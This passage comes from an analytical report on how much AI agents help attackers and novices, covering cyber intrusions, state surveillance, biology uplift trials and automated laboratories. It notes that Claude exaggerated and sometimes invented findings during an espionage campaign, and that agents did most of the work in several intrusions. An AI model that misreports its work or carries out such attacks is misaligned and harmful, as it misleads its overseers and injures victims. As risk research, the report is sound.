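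But the program grew much faster than scheduled. The earliest plan was dated 27 November 2025, and by 4 December, according to a test report, the program worked and had more than 88,000 lines of code. Check Point concluded that an AI model had written the plans, including the description of the three teams, and that one capable developer had probably directed an agent to write almost all the code. When the researchers gave the same plans to an agent, it produced code much like VoidLink's.

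The pace of about 12,600 lines a day is believable, since it is roughly a quarter of what Sumner's agents averaged while translating Bun. The contrast with 30 weeks is less informative, because that figure came from an AI's plan and not from experience of building such a program. VoidLink also wasn't finished after a week, and Check Point saw the developer keep adding to it.

Cisco's security research group, Talos, found victims of VoidLink from September 2025, two months before the earliest plan, and believes those attacks used an older version. The developer may therefore have spent the reported week of development rebuilding an existing tool. Talos also says several teams seem to have worked on VoidLink, although the AI-written plans would give that impression regardless of how many people were involved. It thinks the attackers who used VoidLink had been active since at least 2019, and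 they apparently didn't use AI in the attacks themselves. Talos can't rule out that the attacks were authorised security exercises.

We are fairly confident that agents wrote most of VoidLink and did so quickly, but less confident that one person built it from nothing in a week.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and broke into a handful. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the next step.

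Anthropic calls the group well-resourced and professionally coordinated, so the campaign shows what agents add to a skilled organisation. If people did only 10–20% of the work, the same staff could in principle have run five to ten times as many operations. That estimate is probably too high, because agents may do a lot of work that a human team wouldn't need to do. For example, if people did 15 of a campaign's 100 units of activity, but a team without AI could have got the same result with 50, the saving in human work would be about threefold rather than almost sevenfold. Claude also exaggerated its findings and sometimes made them up, so people had to check them.

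Outside experts were sceptical. Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025) quotes Dan Tentler, a security researcher who refused to believe that attackers could get so much more out of the models than everyone else. The article also raises the possibility that the group would have succeeded more often with ordinary methods. Nobody can tell, because we don't know how many of the 30 targets a human team would have breached.

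Academics disagreed about what was new. In Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*, Katerina Mitrokotsa of the University of St. Gallen says existing automation could have saved about as much effort. Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia and NYU, calls the attacks themselves trivial but thinks it matters that an AI largely ran the sequence of steps.

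Other critics complained that they couldn't check the account. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* reports that Anthropic published none of the technical traces that normally help other defenders recognise an attack. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the company of scaring people so that governments would regulate open models out of existence. A day after its announcement, Anthropic corrected the claim that Claude had made thousands of requests per second. Claude had made thousands of requests, often several per second.

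Tentler's doubt looks weak now that engineers have agents work for hours on lawful software with little help. The complaint about evidence is stronger, because an estimate of how much work a model did is hard for outsiders to check, and a high estimate makes the seller's product look more capable. Anthropic's September 2026 report gives technical traces for many of its cases, which other companies can use to confirm that an attack happened, but not how much of it Claude carried out.

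### Surveillance with fewer staff

That later report includes two surveillance cases in which AI took the place of staff. In the first, Anthropic found that a single customer, probably an independent consultant in Mali's capital, used Claude to engineer an interception system for the country's intelligence service. The system covers all three national mobile networks, with about 25 million SIM cards between them. Anthropic says Claude did most of the project's engineering. The company banned the account, but that stopped only the design work, because the intelligence service runs the finished system on its own computers with a local AI model.

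The consultant did the work of a team of engineers but still needed the state to connect the software to three national phone networks. A private group with the same software couldn't have made that connection, so the case is better evidence of what small teams can do for governments than of what they can do alone.

Using an AI also removed the check that Davidson and his co-authors described, because it replaced engineers who might have refused to do the work. According to Anthropic, the consultant designed the system to avoid a Malian law that requires a court order to see certain records.

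The other case is a Chinese intelligence unit that monitors religious groups. Anthropic says the unit once had many teams of analysts and is now a single office that uses an AI assistant to produce thousands of investigations a month. The company's detailed account describes one operator running four streams of work at once, compiling files on Catholic, Tibetan Buddhist and other religious figures from sources in several languages. That account doesn't mention the earlier teams, so the size of the staff reduction is less certain than the large amount of work one person now does.

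We also don't know whether the investigations are any good. If the office produced 2,000 a month, one person checking them all would have less than five minutes for each. Investigations checked that quickly might be useless to an agency that wants to understand a few people well, but adequate for one that wants a file on everybody.

### Break-ins by individuals and small groups

The same report covers intrusions by criminals, activists and spies, including a lone French-speaking activist who attacked European political parties and media, and affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective known for large data thefts. *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026), from Amazon's cloud-computing business AWS, describes an attacker with little skill. Reuters' *How one hacker used AI agents and a few thousand dollars* (2026) describes a hacker whom a security researcher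 watched at work.

| Who | Time | What AI did | Result | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One French-speaking activist | About a month in spring 2026 | Helped at every stage, including building tools | Access to at least 14 of 42 targets | Anthropic |
| An affiliate of ShinyHunters | About 34 hours for one theft | Nearly all the work | Access credentials from more than 40 companies | Anthropic |
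| A Russian-speaking person or small group of low to medium skill | Under six weeks in early 2026 | Planning, tool-building and reports | Access to over 600 network devices in more than 55 countries | AWS |
| One Chinese-speaking hacker | About two weeks in October 2026 | Almost all the work | Break-ins at the websites of more than 100 companies | Reuters |

The Reuters case is especially useful because it doesn't rely on an AI provider's account. Snorre Fagerland, of the security company NorForge, watched the hacker's agents at work, and Reuters independently identified the victims by reviewing the activity. Reuters couldn't establish how much data the hacker took. The researchers estimated the cost at about $5,000, or less than $50 per company (Deccan Chronicle, *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Dollars*, 2026).

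Working alone with Claude, the French-speaking activist also built a search engine that combined tens of millions of stolen records, so that anyone could look up people linked to a political movement by name. The campaign ran on AI access stolen from Anthropic's customers, so the activist didn't have to pay what large projects with agents usually cost.

Some descriptions of these cases make the people sound less capable than they were. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* attributes one to two Chinese undergraduates, whose agents found more than a dozen possible unknown software flaws in a month. Anthropic describes a larger group of operators, two of whom were undergraduates. The two weren't yet experts, but both were studying computing, and one had interned at a security company and was applying for a job in offensive hacking.

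A long list of victims doesn't show that an attacker is skilled. Suppose a novice can break into 2% of the organisations he tries, and has time to try 50 a year. He can expect one victim a year. If agents let him try 5,000, he can expect 100, even if his success rate is still 2%.

The attacker in the AWS case fits this description well. AWS attributes the attacker's success to basic security lapses by the victims, and says that almost everything the attacker tried beyond the simplest attacks failed. The AI produced technically accurate plans, but the attacker couldn't adapt when a victim's network differed from what the plan assumed, and instead moved on to easier targets. Agents may have become better at adapting on their own since then. Fagerland took his October case as evidence that commercially available agents can complete complex intrusions without human help.

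### A study of 832 banned accounts

We can't tell from individual cases whether skill still matters across a population of attackers. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They matched what each user asked for against a public catalogue of attack techniques. They also gave each user a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the user's threat profile, the AI's contribution, and the actual or potential harm.

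The median user got help with 16 techniques. Guru and colleagues say that five years ago, that many might have suggested a well-resourced and mature operation. The number of techniques is now a poor guide to how dangerous someone is. The Chinese espionage group scored the maximum of 100 with 30 techniques, while several low-risk users had more than 30. The group differed in how it chained the techniques together, with an agent carrying out one after another.

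Technical skill was only weakly correlated with the other parts of the risk score (0.28), accounting for about 8% of the variation in the rest of the score. The share of users at medium risk or above rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain some of the rise, but they also saw more people of low and middling skill using AI during live attacks, not just to prepare for them.

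The study doesn't measure whether attackers succeed, so it doesn't show that skilled and unskilled attackers now do equally well. Its score reflects how worrying a user's activity is, and a user can ask for help with 16 techniques and fail at all of them.

The study included only accounts with enough detail to classify, which may also hide the value of skill. If 1,000 unskilled people and 100 skilled people tried to misuse a model, and 5% of the unskilled and 50% of the skilled got far enough to leave a detailed record, the sample would contain 50 of each. The two groups might look very similar, even though the skilled people were ten times as likely to get that far.

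### Which cases become public

Anthropic says it chose the most notable and novel cases for its September report, and that they aren't typical. Security companies also have a reason to choose striking cases, because they sell protection against the threats they describe. So we can't learn from these reports how often people succeed, just as we can't from companies' accounts of their lawful projects.

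Investigators also tend to catch careless people. VoidLink's developer left the plans exposed, the attacker in the AWS case stored victims' data unprotected, and Fagerland found his hacker while scanning the web for software that users had accidentally exposed. *A newbie hacker used "vague, low-skill prompts" in Claude and Codex* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes a beginner who breached 14 companies but whose work had serious flaws. More careful people may have done similar things without anyone noticing. The public cases could therefore exaggerate how much a typical attacker achieves with agents and understate what the best ones can do.

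Forums give a better view of ordinary criminals. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, drew on a collection of more than 100 million posts and messages from the cybercrime underground. They found little sign that AI was helping people overcome a lack of skill. Coding assistants mostly helped people who could already program, and beginners got more use out of ready-made attack scripts. AI had a greater effect in areas that criminals had already automated, such as networks of fake social media accounts and some kinds of fraud.

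The uplift for beginners was small because someone who can already download a working tool gains little from an agent that writes another. But the study came out in March 2026, before several of the cases above. Forums may also be a poor place to look for the most capable criminals, who leave far fewer traces there, according to Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest January-February 2026* (2026).

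The same digest suggests that providers could see much of the serious misuse, at least in early 2026. Many forum users wanted to run models on their own computers to escape moderation, but those who tried were mostly disappointed. One seller of hacking tools said running models locally was more trouble than it was worth, and found commercial models more useful despite their restrictions.

### Labour, skill and expertise

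People often cite these cases as evidence for three different claims: that agents replace labour, that they replace skill, and that they make novices equal to experts.

The evidence that agents replace labour is strong. VoidLink's developer, Mali's consultant and the hacker Fagerland watched all did far more than one person could have done by hand, and lawful projects such as the Bun rewrite provide much more detailed evidence of the same effect. But most of the unlawful cases involve breaking into existing systems, which can require finding only one weakness. VoidLink, the interception system and the activist's search engine are better evidence about building complex systems, although all three are software and the interception system also needed a government's involvement.

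Agents also replace some skills. Anthropic describes someone in China who spoke no Arabic but spent several days trying to recruit informants in Syria, with Claude writing messages in the local dialect and translating the replies. A few years ago that would have required a fluent speaker. The French-speaking activist worked with Claude to exploit a software flaw that nobody had documented, though we don't know how much this person could have done without help. The repeated failures in the AWS case show limits to how far agents can replace skill, at least in early 2026.

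The reported cases don't show whether novices can now match experts. Anthropic comes close to claiming that they can when it says that sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers, and that criminal and state-backed groups now differ mainly in intent. But its examples include experienced criminals and a Russian espionage operation, and their similar methods don't show what a novice could do. A fair test would give novices and experts the same agents and targets, and none of these cases does that.

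The rough comparisons available suggest that expertise still matters. Check Point attributes VoidLink's quality to a developer who knew security deeply and worked in a disciplined way. Most forum users ask for malicious code as if they were typing into a search engine, and their results are much cruder. People also still choose the targets, review what the agents find and decide how to profit from it. Anthropic notes that in several of its most serious cases, a person directed every step.

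Novices could still become much more dangerous without catching up to experts. If agents raised a novice's chance of breaking into a well-defended company from 1% to 20%, and an expert's from 20% to 60%, the gap between them would grow from 19 to 40 percentage points, but the novice would be as dangerous to that company as an expert used to be.

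## Measuring how much AI helps people with laboratory work

A controlled trial can show how well people using AI would have done without it, which reports of crimes can't. Researchers have run a few such trials in biology, where mistakes may take days to show and correct advice may not be enough to succeed. The trials use harmless laboratory tasks that resemble steps in potentially dangerous work.

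### How an uplift trial works

Researchers recruit people, usually novices, and randomly divide them into two groups. One group can use AI and the internet, while the control group can use only the internet. Both groups attempt the same tasks, and the researchers estimate uplift by comparing their success rates.

People who choose to use AI may be more curious or better with computers than people who don't, so they might do better even without it. Random assignment spreads such traits roughly evenly between the groups, including traits that nobody thought to measure. The control group gets the internet because a real novice would have it.

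In good trials, researchers also decide in advance what counts as success. If AI has no effect and they look at twenty independent measures, there is a 64% chance that at least one will seem significant at the usual 5% level. Researchers who chose their measure after seeing the results could report that one.

These trials are often called human uplift studies. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) calls the name a misnomer because some of the trials find that AI doesn't help.

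### Why a high test score isn't uplift

The Virology Capabilities Test contains questions about solving practical problems in virology experiments. According to METR, OpenAI's o3 model beat 94% of virology experts in early 2025 on questions in their own specialties. This is good evidence of the model's knowledge. How much AI helps a person also depends on whether they ask the right questions, recognise bad answers and can carry out good ones, and on how much they would have managed without it.

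Suppose a model gives the right advice 90% of the time, and a novice searching the web would find it 60% of the time. If the novice can carry out the right advice only 10% of the time, AI raises the chance of success from 6% to 9%, an uplift of three percentage points despite the model's excellent score.

The same caution applies to newer tests. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, from November 2026, introduces 100 routine tasks in which agents interpret raw experimental data. An agent that did well could be very useful to a scientist with a puzzling result, but the test measures the agent alone and has no control group, so it doesn't measure how much agents help people.

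### Eight weeks in a laboratory

The largest trial so far took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. Active Site, a research nonprofit, recruited 153 novices, about four fifths of them undergraduates. Half came from biological subjects, but none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues published the results in February 2026 in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*.

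Everyone first had four hours of training in using AI. Then 77 people could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, while 76 could use the internet with AI blocked. They could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, which is about a month of full-time work. Staff taught them safety but not technique, so they had to work out for themselves which methods, materials and equipment to use. They could try each task as often as they liked.

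The five tasks were pipetting, cell culture (keeping human cells alive and growing), molecular cloning (assembling pieces of DNA), virus production and measuring RNA. Cell culture, cloning and virus production formed the core sequence, which stands in for the main steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants worked with a virus that can't reproduce by itself.

Before the trial began, the researchers registered completion of the whole core sequence as the main criterion of success. Participants handed in samples under code names, and two couriers mixed the samples from both groups so that the assessors couldn't tell who had used AI. The researchers lowered the threshold for virus production after the last session, but they didn't yet know who was in which group, so they couldn't have chosen the change to favour either group.

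| Task | Succeeded with AI | Succeeded with internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Pipetting | 82% | 78% |
| Cell culture | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Molecular cloning | 16% | 18% |
| Virus production | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| Whole core sequence | 5.2% | 6.6% |

### What nine successes can tell us

Only nine people completed the core sequence, four with AI and five without. The P value was 0.759, meaning that if AI made no difference, the AI group would still do at least this well about 76% of the time. The trial therefore gave no evidence that AI helped people complete the sequence.

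The study also didn't give good evidence that AI was useless. If two more people in the AI group had finished, that group would have had the higher success rate, 7.8% to 6.6%. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the AI group's success rate to the other group's runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate by about three quarters to AI multiplying it by more than two and a half.

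Hong and colleagues had planned the trial for much higher success rates, 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the success rate they saw, a trial of this size has only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would raise the rate from 6.6% to about 12%. It has a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

Other people were also too optimistic about the novices. Before the results came out, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 people with a record of accurate forecasting, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The median forecast was a success rate of 12% without AI and 27% with it. The virologists were furthest off, at 30% and 40%. The trial rules out a success rate near 27% for these novices and models. But the median forecasts imply that AI would multiply the success rate by 2.25,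 which is within the trial's confidence interval for that ratio.

Cell culture gives a more precise comparison, because more than half of the participants succeeded at it. The AI group's success rate was 13.5 percentage points higher, and the group finished about six days sooner. The P value for the difference in success was 0.059, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the gap was wider (79.7% against 62.5%) and the P value was 0.025. That comparison is less trustworthy because it excludes people after random assignment, and having AI may have affected who stayed.

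The researchers also tested four tasks separately. If AI had no effect on any of them and the tests were independent, there would be about a 22% chance of at least one P value as low as 0.059. AI probably helped with cell culture, but its P value of 0.059 isn't strong evidence on its own.

Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI makes success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so they had some freedom in picking a method, but the alternatives they tried gave similar results.

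The AI group was also ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. The steps aren't independent, though. Someone who never starts a task also fails every later step in it, so an early lead can be counted several times. In an analysis of how far each person got, the probability that AI helped was between 81% and 96%, depending on the task. A modest benefit is the most likely explanation of all these results.

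### Missing skill and bad advice

Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, above any single AI model. Hong and colleagues suggest that some things, such as how to keep a sample free of contamination or recognise healthy cells, are easier to learn from a demonstration than from text. This fits the idea that laboratory work is partly physical skill. The ratings don't show that YouTube was more useful than AI as a whole, because participants rated each model separately, and the AI group used the models more often than any single website.

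Between the second week and the eighth, the AI group became somewhat less confident in the models, while the control group became more convinced that AI would have helped them. Many participants may not have used the models well. Four in ten never uploaded a photograph, so the models had to rely on a novice's description of what had gone wrong. But the heaviest users weren't clearly more successful at cell culture, so using AI more wouldn't necessarily have helped.

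Some of the advice was also wrong. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) describes a reanalysis by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and RAND that drew on participants' conversations with the models and their laboratory notebooks. In the cloning task, participants first had to choose which of the supplied pieces of DNA to join, which can be done entirely on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 of the 60 AI users who got that far as having requested the right pieces, but many of them had also requested wrong ones.

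According to the notebooks, only 29 of the 60 people who reached this stage used a combination and a method in their last attempt that could have worked. The other 31 had plans that would have failed even if a skilled person had carried them out. Of the 29, 12 (41%) succeeded.

Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions better. If better advice had given all 60 people a workable plan, and 41% of them had then succeeded, about 25 of the 77 people in the AI group would have completed the task, or 32%, twice the actual rate. The other 35 of the 60 would still have failed, so practical skill would have remained a serious obstacle. The 32% estimate is probably too high, because people who didn't notice bad advice may also have been worse at the practical work. Even so, the trial's result for cloning partly reflects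 faults that developers have since corrected.

### A pilot at Los Alamos

A smaller study, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025), used a different laboratory task. Its participants were ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had never worked in a biology laboratory, and their task was to get harmless bacteria to make a protein. Five had the internet and o1, an OpenAI model from 2024, and the other five had only the internet.

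On the first attempt, three of the five people with AI completed the three-day task, compared with one of the five without. If AI made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large in AI's favour about 26% of the time. One more person in each group succeeded on a second attempt. The paper gives the control group's final total as three, but the successes it describes for that group add up to two. Staff also helped people who were stuck, which probably made the groups' results more alike.

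The researchers' observations are the more useful part of the pilot. In early sessions they used a version of ChatGPT that could take in video and sound, and its instructions repeatedly included pressing a red button that the equipment didn't have. The later model didn't have this problem, but its answers were so long and detailed that they slowed people down. Romero-Severson and colleagues concluded that close observation of how people use AI is more valuable in such studies than statistical significance, which a trial this small was unlikely to reach.

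### Large gains on a computer

Novices gain much more from AI when the whole task takes place on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), Zhang, Knight and colleagues gave 57 novices difficult biology questions and programming tasks from eight tests, with up to 13 hours for the longest. The novices answered correctly about 5% of the time without AI and more than 17% of the time with it, or over three times as often. The paper's headline figure of 4.16 is higher because it is a ratio of odds (successes divided by failures) rather than of success rates.

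On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5.1% without AI and 27.7% with it, while experts without AI scored 22.2%. An answer is correct only if it selects every true statement in a list and no false ones, so guessing rarely works. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question while the novices had ample time, so the scores don't show that AI made the novices better virologists than the experts.

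The design has other weaknesses. The scores on the short questions, including the virology ones, come from only ten people, none with a science background, although each answered many questions. These ten alternated between working with and without AI instead of being randomly assigned to one or the other. The other 47 participants did the longer programming tasks and were randomly assigned to work with or without AI.

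AI on its own often did better than a novice using it. On one molecular biology test, the best model scored 49.2% and novices with AI scored 25.3%. Some novices presumably rejected good answers or asked for help in the wrong way. This gap might narrow as people get used to AI, or if they let it do the whole task.

On one task, the AI group did no better, scoring 53.4% against the other group's 58.2%. The researchers had given everyone the most important paper on the subject, and they suspect this removed much of AI's advantage. If so, the same model could greatly help someone who can't find the right paper but barely help someone who already has it. A mistake in the instructions and some refusals by the models also make the result hard to interpret.

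### Planning and doing

A novice can often hand in a model's written answer almost unchanged. In a laboratory, the novice also has to carry out the model's instructions by hand, notice when something has gone wrong, and describe the problem well enough for the model to help, and can fail at any of these steps.

The size of the gain also depends on how well people do without AI. In the laboratory trial, 55% of the control group managed cell culture, so even a perfect assistant couldn't have multiplied the success rate by more than about 1.8. In the computer-based trial, the control group was right only 5% of the time, so the rate could have risen twentyfold. A larger ratio in one trial therefore doesn't always mean that AI helped more with that kind of work.

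Planning a long project is harder than answering questions, and AI may help less with it. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which Amazon and outside specialists, including Ackerman, asked 527 people with little or no relevant training to plan attacks in invented scenarios. Experts then graded the plans without knowing who had used AI. By the study's standard, an unreleased model gave material uplift for radiological plans but not for biological, chemical or nuclear ones. After Amazon added safeguards, a later test found no material uplift for radiological plans either.

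That standard was demanding. AI had to improve a score by at least a tenth of the scale, with statistical significance, both when people started from nothing and when they revised an existing plan, so smaller benefits could easily have fallen short. But the study also shows that a model can give good instruction without producing uplift. Experts judged the model's instruction to be at expert level for 69% of the chemical plans written with AI, yet the plans as a whole didn't improve enough to meet the standard.

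Nobody carried out the plans, so their scores are experts' guesses about what would have happened. The 2026 review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* warns against directly comparing uplift estimates from written tests with those from laboratory work. It recommends separately measuring how well people find information, plan experiments, troubleshoot, do physical work and recover from failure. That would make it easier to see which part of a project AI had improved and which part was now the bottleneck.

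The gap extends beyond novices. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT that found researchers use AI a great deal but get less help from it in the laboratory.

### What the trials leave out

Models change faster than researchers can test them. A METR researcher helped lead the Cambridge trial, and METR counted four launches of leading models while the trial was running. The trial cost $1.9 million and took a four-person team more than a year, and the results came out six months after the last session. METR suggests running a new trial every six months.

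As of early December 2026, nobody seems to have published a laboratory trial of novices using agents or 2026 models. After learning the 2025 results, the forecasters in Parry and colleagues' survey expected 7% of the AI group to complete the core sequence if the trial were repeated in 2026, and 11% if it were repeated in 2030. They hadn't seen the evidence about bad advice, so their forecasts look rather low.

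Participants in Cambridge consulted the models by chat and did the rest themselves. An agent with suitable software might have compared the DNA sequences, chosen the pieces and checked its choice. The trial is therefore weak evidence of how much AI agents can help with the parts of a project done on a computer, where agents have improved most.

Four hours of training is also very little. One of the 16 practitioners Paskov and colleagues interviewed expected a complete beginner at using AI to gain almost nothing from it, but thought that person might succeed after six months of learning to use it. Several others pointed out that a trial can cover only a few of the ways to reach a goal, so finding no uplift on one route doesn't rule it out on another.

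The participants worked alone and couldn't ask other people for help. A small group could do better simply by having more members. If ten novices each had an independent 6.6% chance of completing the core sequence, there would be a 49% chance that at least one would complete it. The group could improve its chances further by dividing the tasks according to who was good at what.

Keeping AI from a control group is also harder than keeping a new drug from one, because anyone can open a chatbot at home. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for such tests, warns that bonuses for good results may tempt people to cheat this way. In Cambridge, 4 of the 76 people in the control group admitted to using AI occasionally, and leaving them out didn't change the conclusions. Researchers also can't hide from people whether they have AI, so those who expect it to help may try harder if they have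 it or give up sooner if they don't.

Volunteers who earn an hourly wage and a bonus have different motives from someone with a cause. A committed person might work for years instead of eight weeks, but might also have to work in secret, with nobody on hand to prevent accidents. We don't know which difference matters more. The models in the Cambridge trial also ran without the filters that normally detect dangerous requests. Filters that worked well would make AI less useful to a real attacker, but in the computer-based trial, about 90% of the people with AI showed no sign of difficulty with the models' safeguards.

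Active Site also provided a fully equipped laboratory and a stock of materials. Participants had to choose the right materials from a list, but they didn't have to obtain them, set up a laboratory or combine the separate tasks into one continuous project. A group starting with nothing would also have to do all three.

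## Materials, equipment and scaling up

A group that wants to make a physical product has to equip a laboratory, which Active Site did for the novices in Cambridge. It also has to make something that worked once work every time. Software builders avoid most of this because a computer can copy a finished program for almost nothing, while each copy of a physical product takes more materials and work.

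### After the design

A group that has a design or a small sample still has to make enough of the product, keep it from spoiling, test it and combine it with the other parts. In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, Ouagrham-Gormley criticises assessments of biological weapons for usually considering only whether a new technology would help a small group design a biological agent, which isn't yet a weapon. Each later stage takes different skills and exposes the product to new conditions and to contamination. Even the American and Soviet programmes sometimes had contamination problems they couldn't overcome, or products that failed partway through.

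Making something in larger quantities often creates new problems. If a cook moves a soup recipe to a pot ten times as wide and ten times as tall, the pot holds a thousand times as much soup but has only a hundred times the surface to lose heat through, so soup that used to cool in half an hour takes about five hours. The cook couldn't learn this from the original recipe. The Soviet factory that needed years to reproduce an institute's product had similar difficulties, though its staff also lacked some of the institute's know-how.

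Physical failures also set a group back further than failed designs, because the group has to remake a spoiled batch from the start but can keep its design. Suppose a project has a design stage and four production stages. Each takes two months and has an 80% chance of working, and a failure in production sends the group back to the start of production. On average, the project takes about 17 months. An agent that did the design instantly would cut this to about 14 months. If the agent instead gave no help with the design but raised each production stage's chance of success to 95%, the project would take less than 12 months.

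An assessment that looked only at design would therefore miss most of the delay and the most useful thing an agent could do. Ouagrham-Gormley treats the difficulty of the later stages as a reason to worry less about AI, but that reasoning holds only if agents are of little use in those stages.

### Laboratories that agents can run

A self-driving laboratory combines automated equipment with software that uses each result to choose the next experiment. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) notes that these laboratories increasingly use agents to operate the equipment's software. This saves people from writing a special program for every task, but errors become more serious because a wrong command can break equipment or waste scarce materials.

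Agents at the Institute of Science Tokyo recently directed nearly all of a physics experiment, described in *Collaborative AI agents for autonomous experimental research with solid-state quantum spins* (Mansouri, Kimura and colleagues, 2026). The agents studied microscopic defects in a diamond, using microwaves to control the defects and a laser to read them. One agent, acting as the principal investigator, rejected 75 proposals from other agents before choosing to investigate how many calibration measurements are needed to predict the defects' behaviour. It then proved a mathematical answer, which other agents checked and tested.

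The first full run met all ten accuracy targets that the agents had set in advance, but the principal investigator judged it inconclusive because separate control measurements had failed. The agent running the instruments found that the signal had been drifting, with a jump when somebody switched on the room lights. The agents changed the procedure but kept the targets, and a new six-hour run passed every check. Aum Shinrikyo's leaders, by contrast, used a product that had failed its tests.

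People had assembled the apparatus, described to the agents what it could do, and set limits on things like voltage. The experiment also suited agents unusually well because software could control almost everything once the equipment was working, and a failed run took a few hours but used hardly any materials.

Chemistry usually involves more physical handling. *Self-Building Labs* (Bai, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), by researchers in Toronto and Amsterdam, describes agents that adapt a laboratory to a new experiment. The agents built a simulated copy of the laboratory from photographs and documentation, practised in it, then refined the movements on real robots. In one experiment, they wrote and ran 236 commands to fill a plate with 96 small samples, then had a robot arm seal the plate and load it into a measuring instrument. When another task needed a holder that didn't exist, they designed,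 printed and installed one.

The agents could often transfer large movements straight from the simulation, but gripping and inserting things took further practice with cameras and force sensors. Some devices failed without reporting an error, so the agents couldn't detect the failure. On one machine, a person had to help them find the right needle depth. People also had to settle some disagreements between agents, and they mixed the starting solutions by hand. Bai and colleagues say the system can start from an empty room, but the real experiments used equipment that people had already installed. The largest demonstrations, including one covering a whole building, were simulations.

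*From Prompts to Protocols* (Angelopoulos, Cahoon and Alterovitz, 2026) reports that an agent turned plain-language requests into laboratory procedures with a 97% success rate on the first attempt. The three laboratories in the study were all simulated, so the result shows that agents can write valid instructions, but not that the experiments would have worked.

### Laboratories that other people run

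A small group may not need its own robots if it can use a cloud laboratory, an automated facility whose customers set up and run experiments over the internet. *Experiment-as-Code Labs* (2026) describes a steep learning curve for customers that gets worse as a laboratory adds instruments. An agent could do much of the work of setting up and running experiments for them.

OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to a cloud laboratory and had it improve a method of making proteins without living cells. The model proposed experiments, the laboratory ran them, and the model used the results to plan the next round. OpenAI's *GPT-5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) reports that the cost fell by 40%, and Shetty's *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* reports that the yield rose by 27%. OpenAI argues that the bottleneck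 in much of life science is repeating experiments, which automated laboratories can speed up. The example supports this for a process that already works and whose results a machine can measure. It is weaker evidence that automated laboratories can help get a new process working or make a product in large amounts.

*Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) discusses AutoDNA, a laboratory in Shanghai where agents turn ordinary requests into experiments with DNA. Turner points out that the system still relies on human expertise, even if the person making the request has none. People built and configured it, prepared its chemicals, restocked it, repaired some faults and interpreted some of the results. The published demonstrations didn't involve living cells or animals, and they didn't test whether novices could do dangerous work.

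Cloud laboratories could therefore reduce the skill a customer needs, although the work itself would require as much skill as before. Lawful companies benefit greatly because they can rent expertise they couldn't afford to employ. The benefit is smaller for a group that needs to hide its purpose, because the laboratory's staff may ask what an experiment is for.

Automated laboratories can also do less than the word "autonomous" suggests. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) warns that a highly integrated laboratory may still be able to do only a few kinds of physical work. It also notes that the team behind A-Lab, a well-known automated materials laboratory, issued a correction in January 2026 that revised its claims about which materials were new and how well it had made them. Unless a person or another system checks the results, a laboratory that runs overnight can keep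 producing mistaken conclusions.

### Agents and biological software

Agents don't need robots to operate the specialised software that biologists use for prediction and design. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (July 2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, divides the resulting risks into two classes. Agents may enable people with less training to use existing tools. They may also increase the maximum possible harm by helping experts do things that were previously impractical.

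*Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, a research post by Righetti, Lukosiute and Black for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), sorts the risks by whether an agent uses a biological AI model, modifies one or helps build a new one. Safety tests that only check whether an agent can use existing tools would miss modifying and building models, which are both largely programming work.

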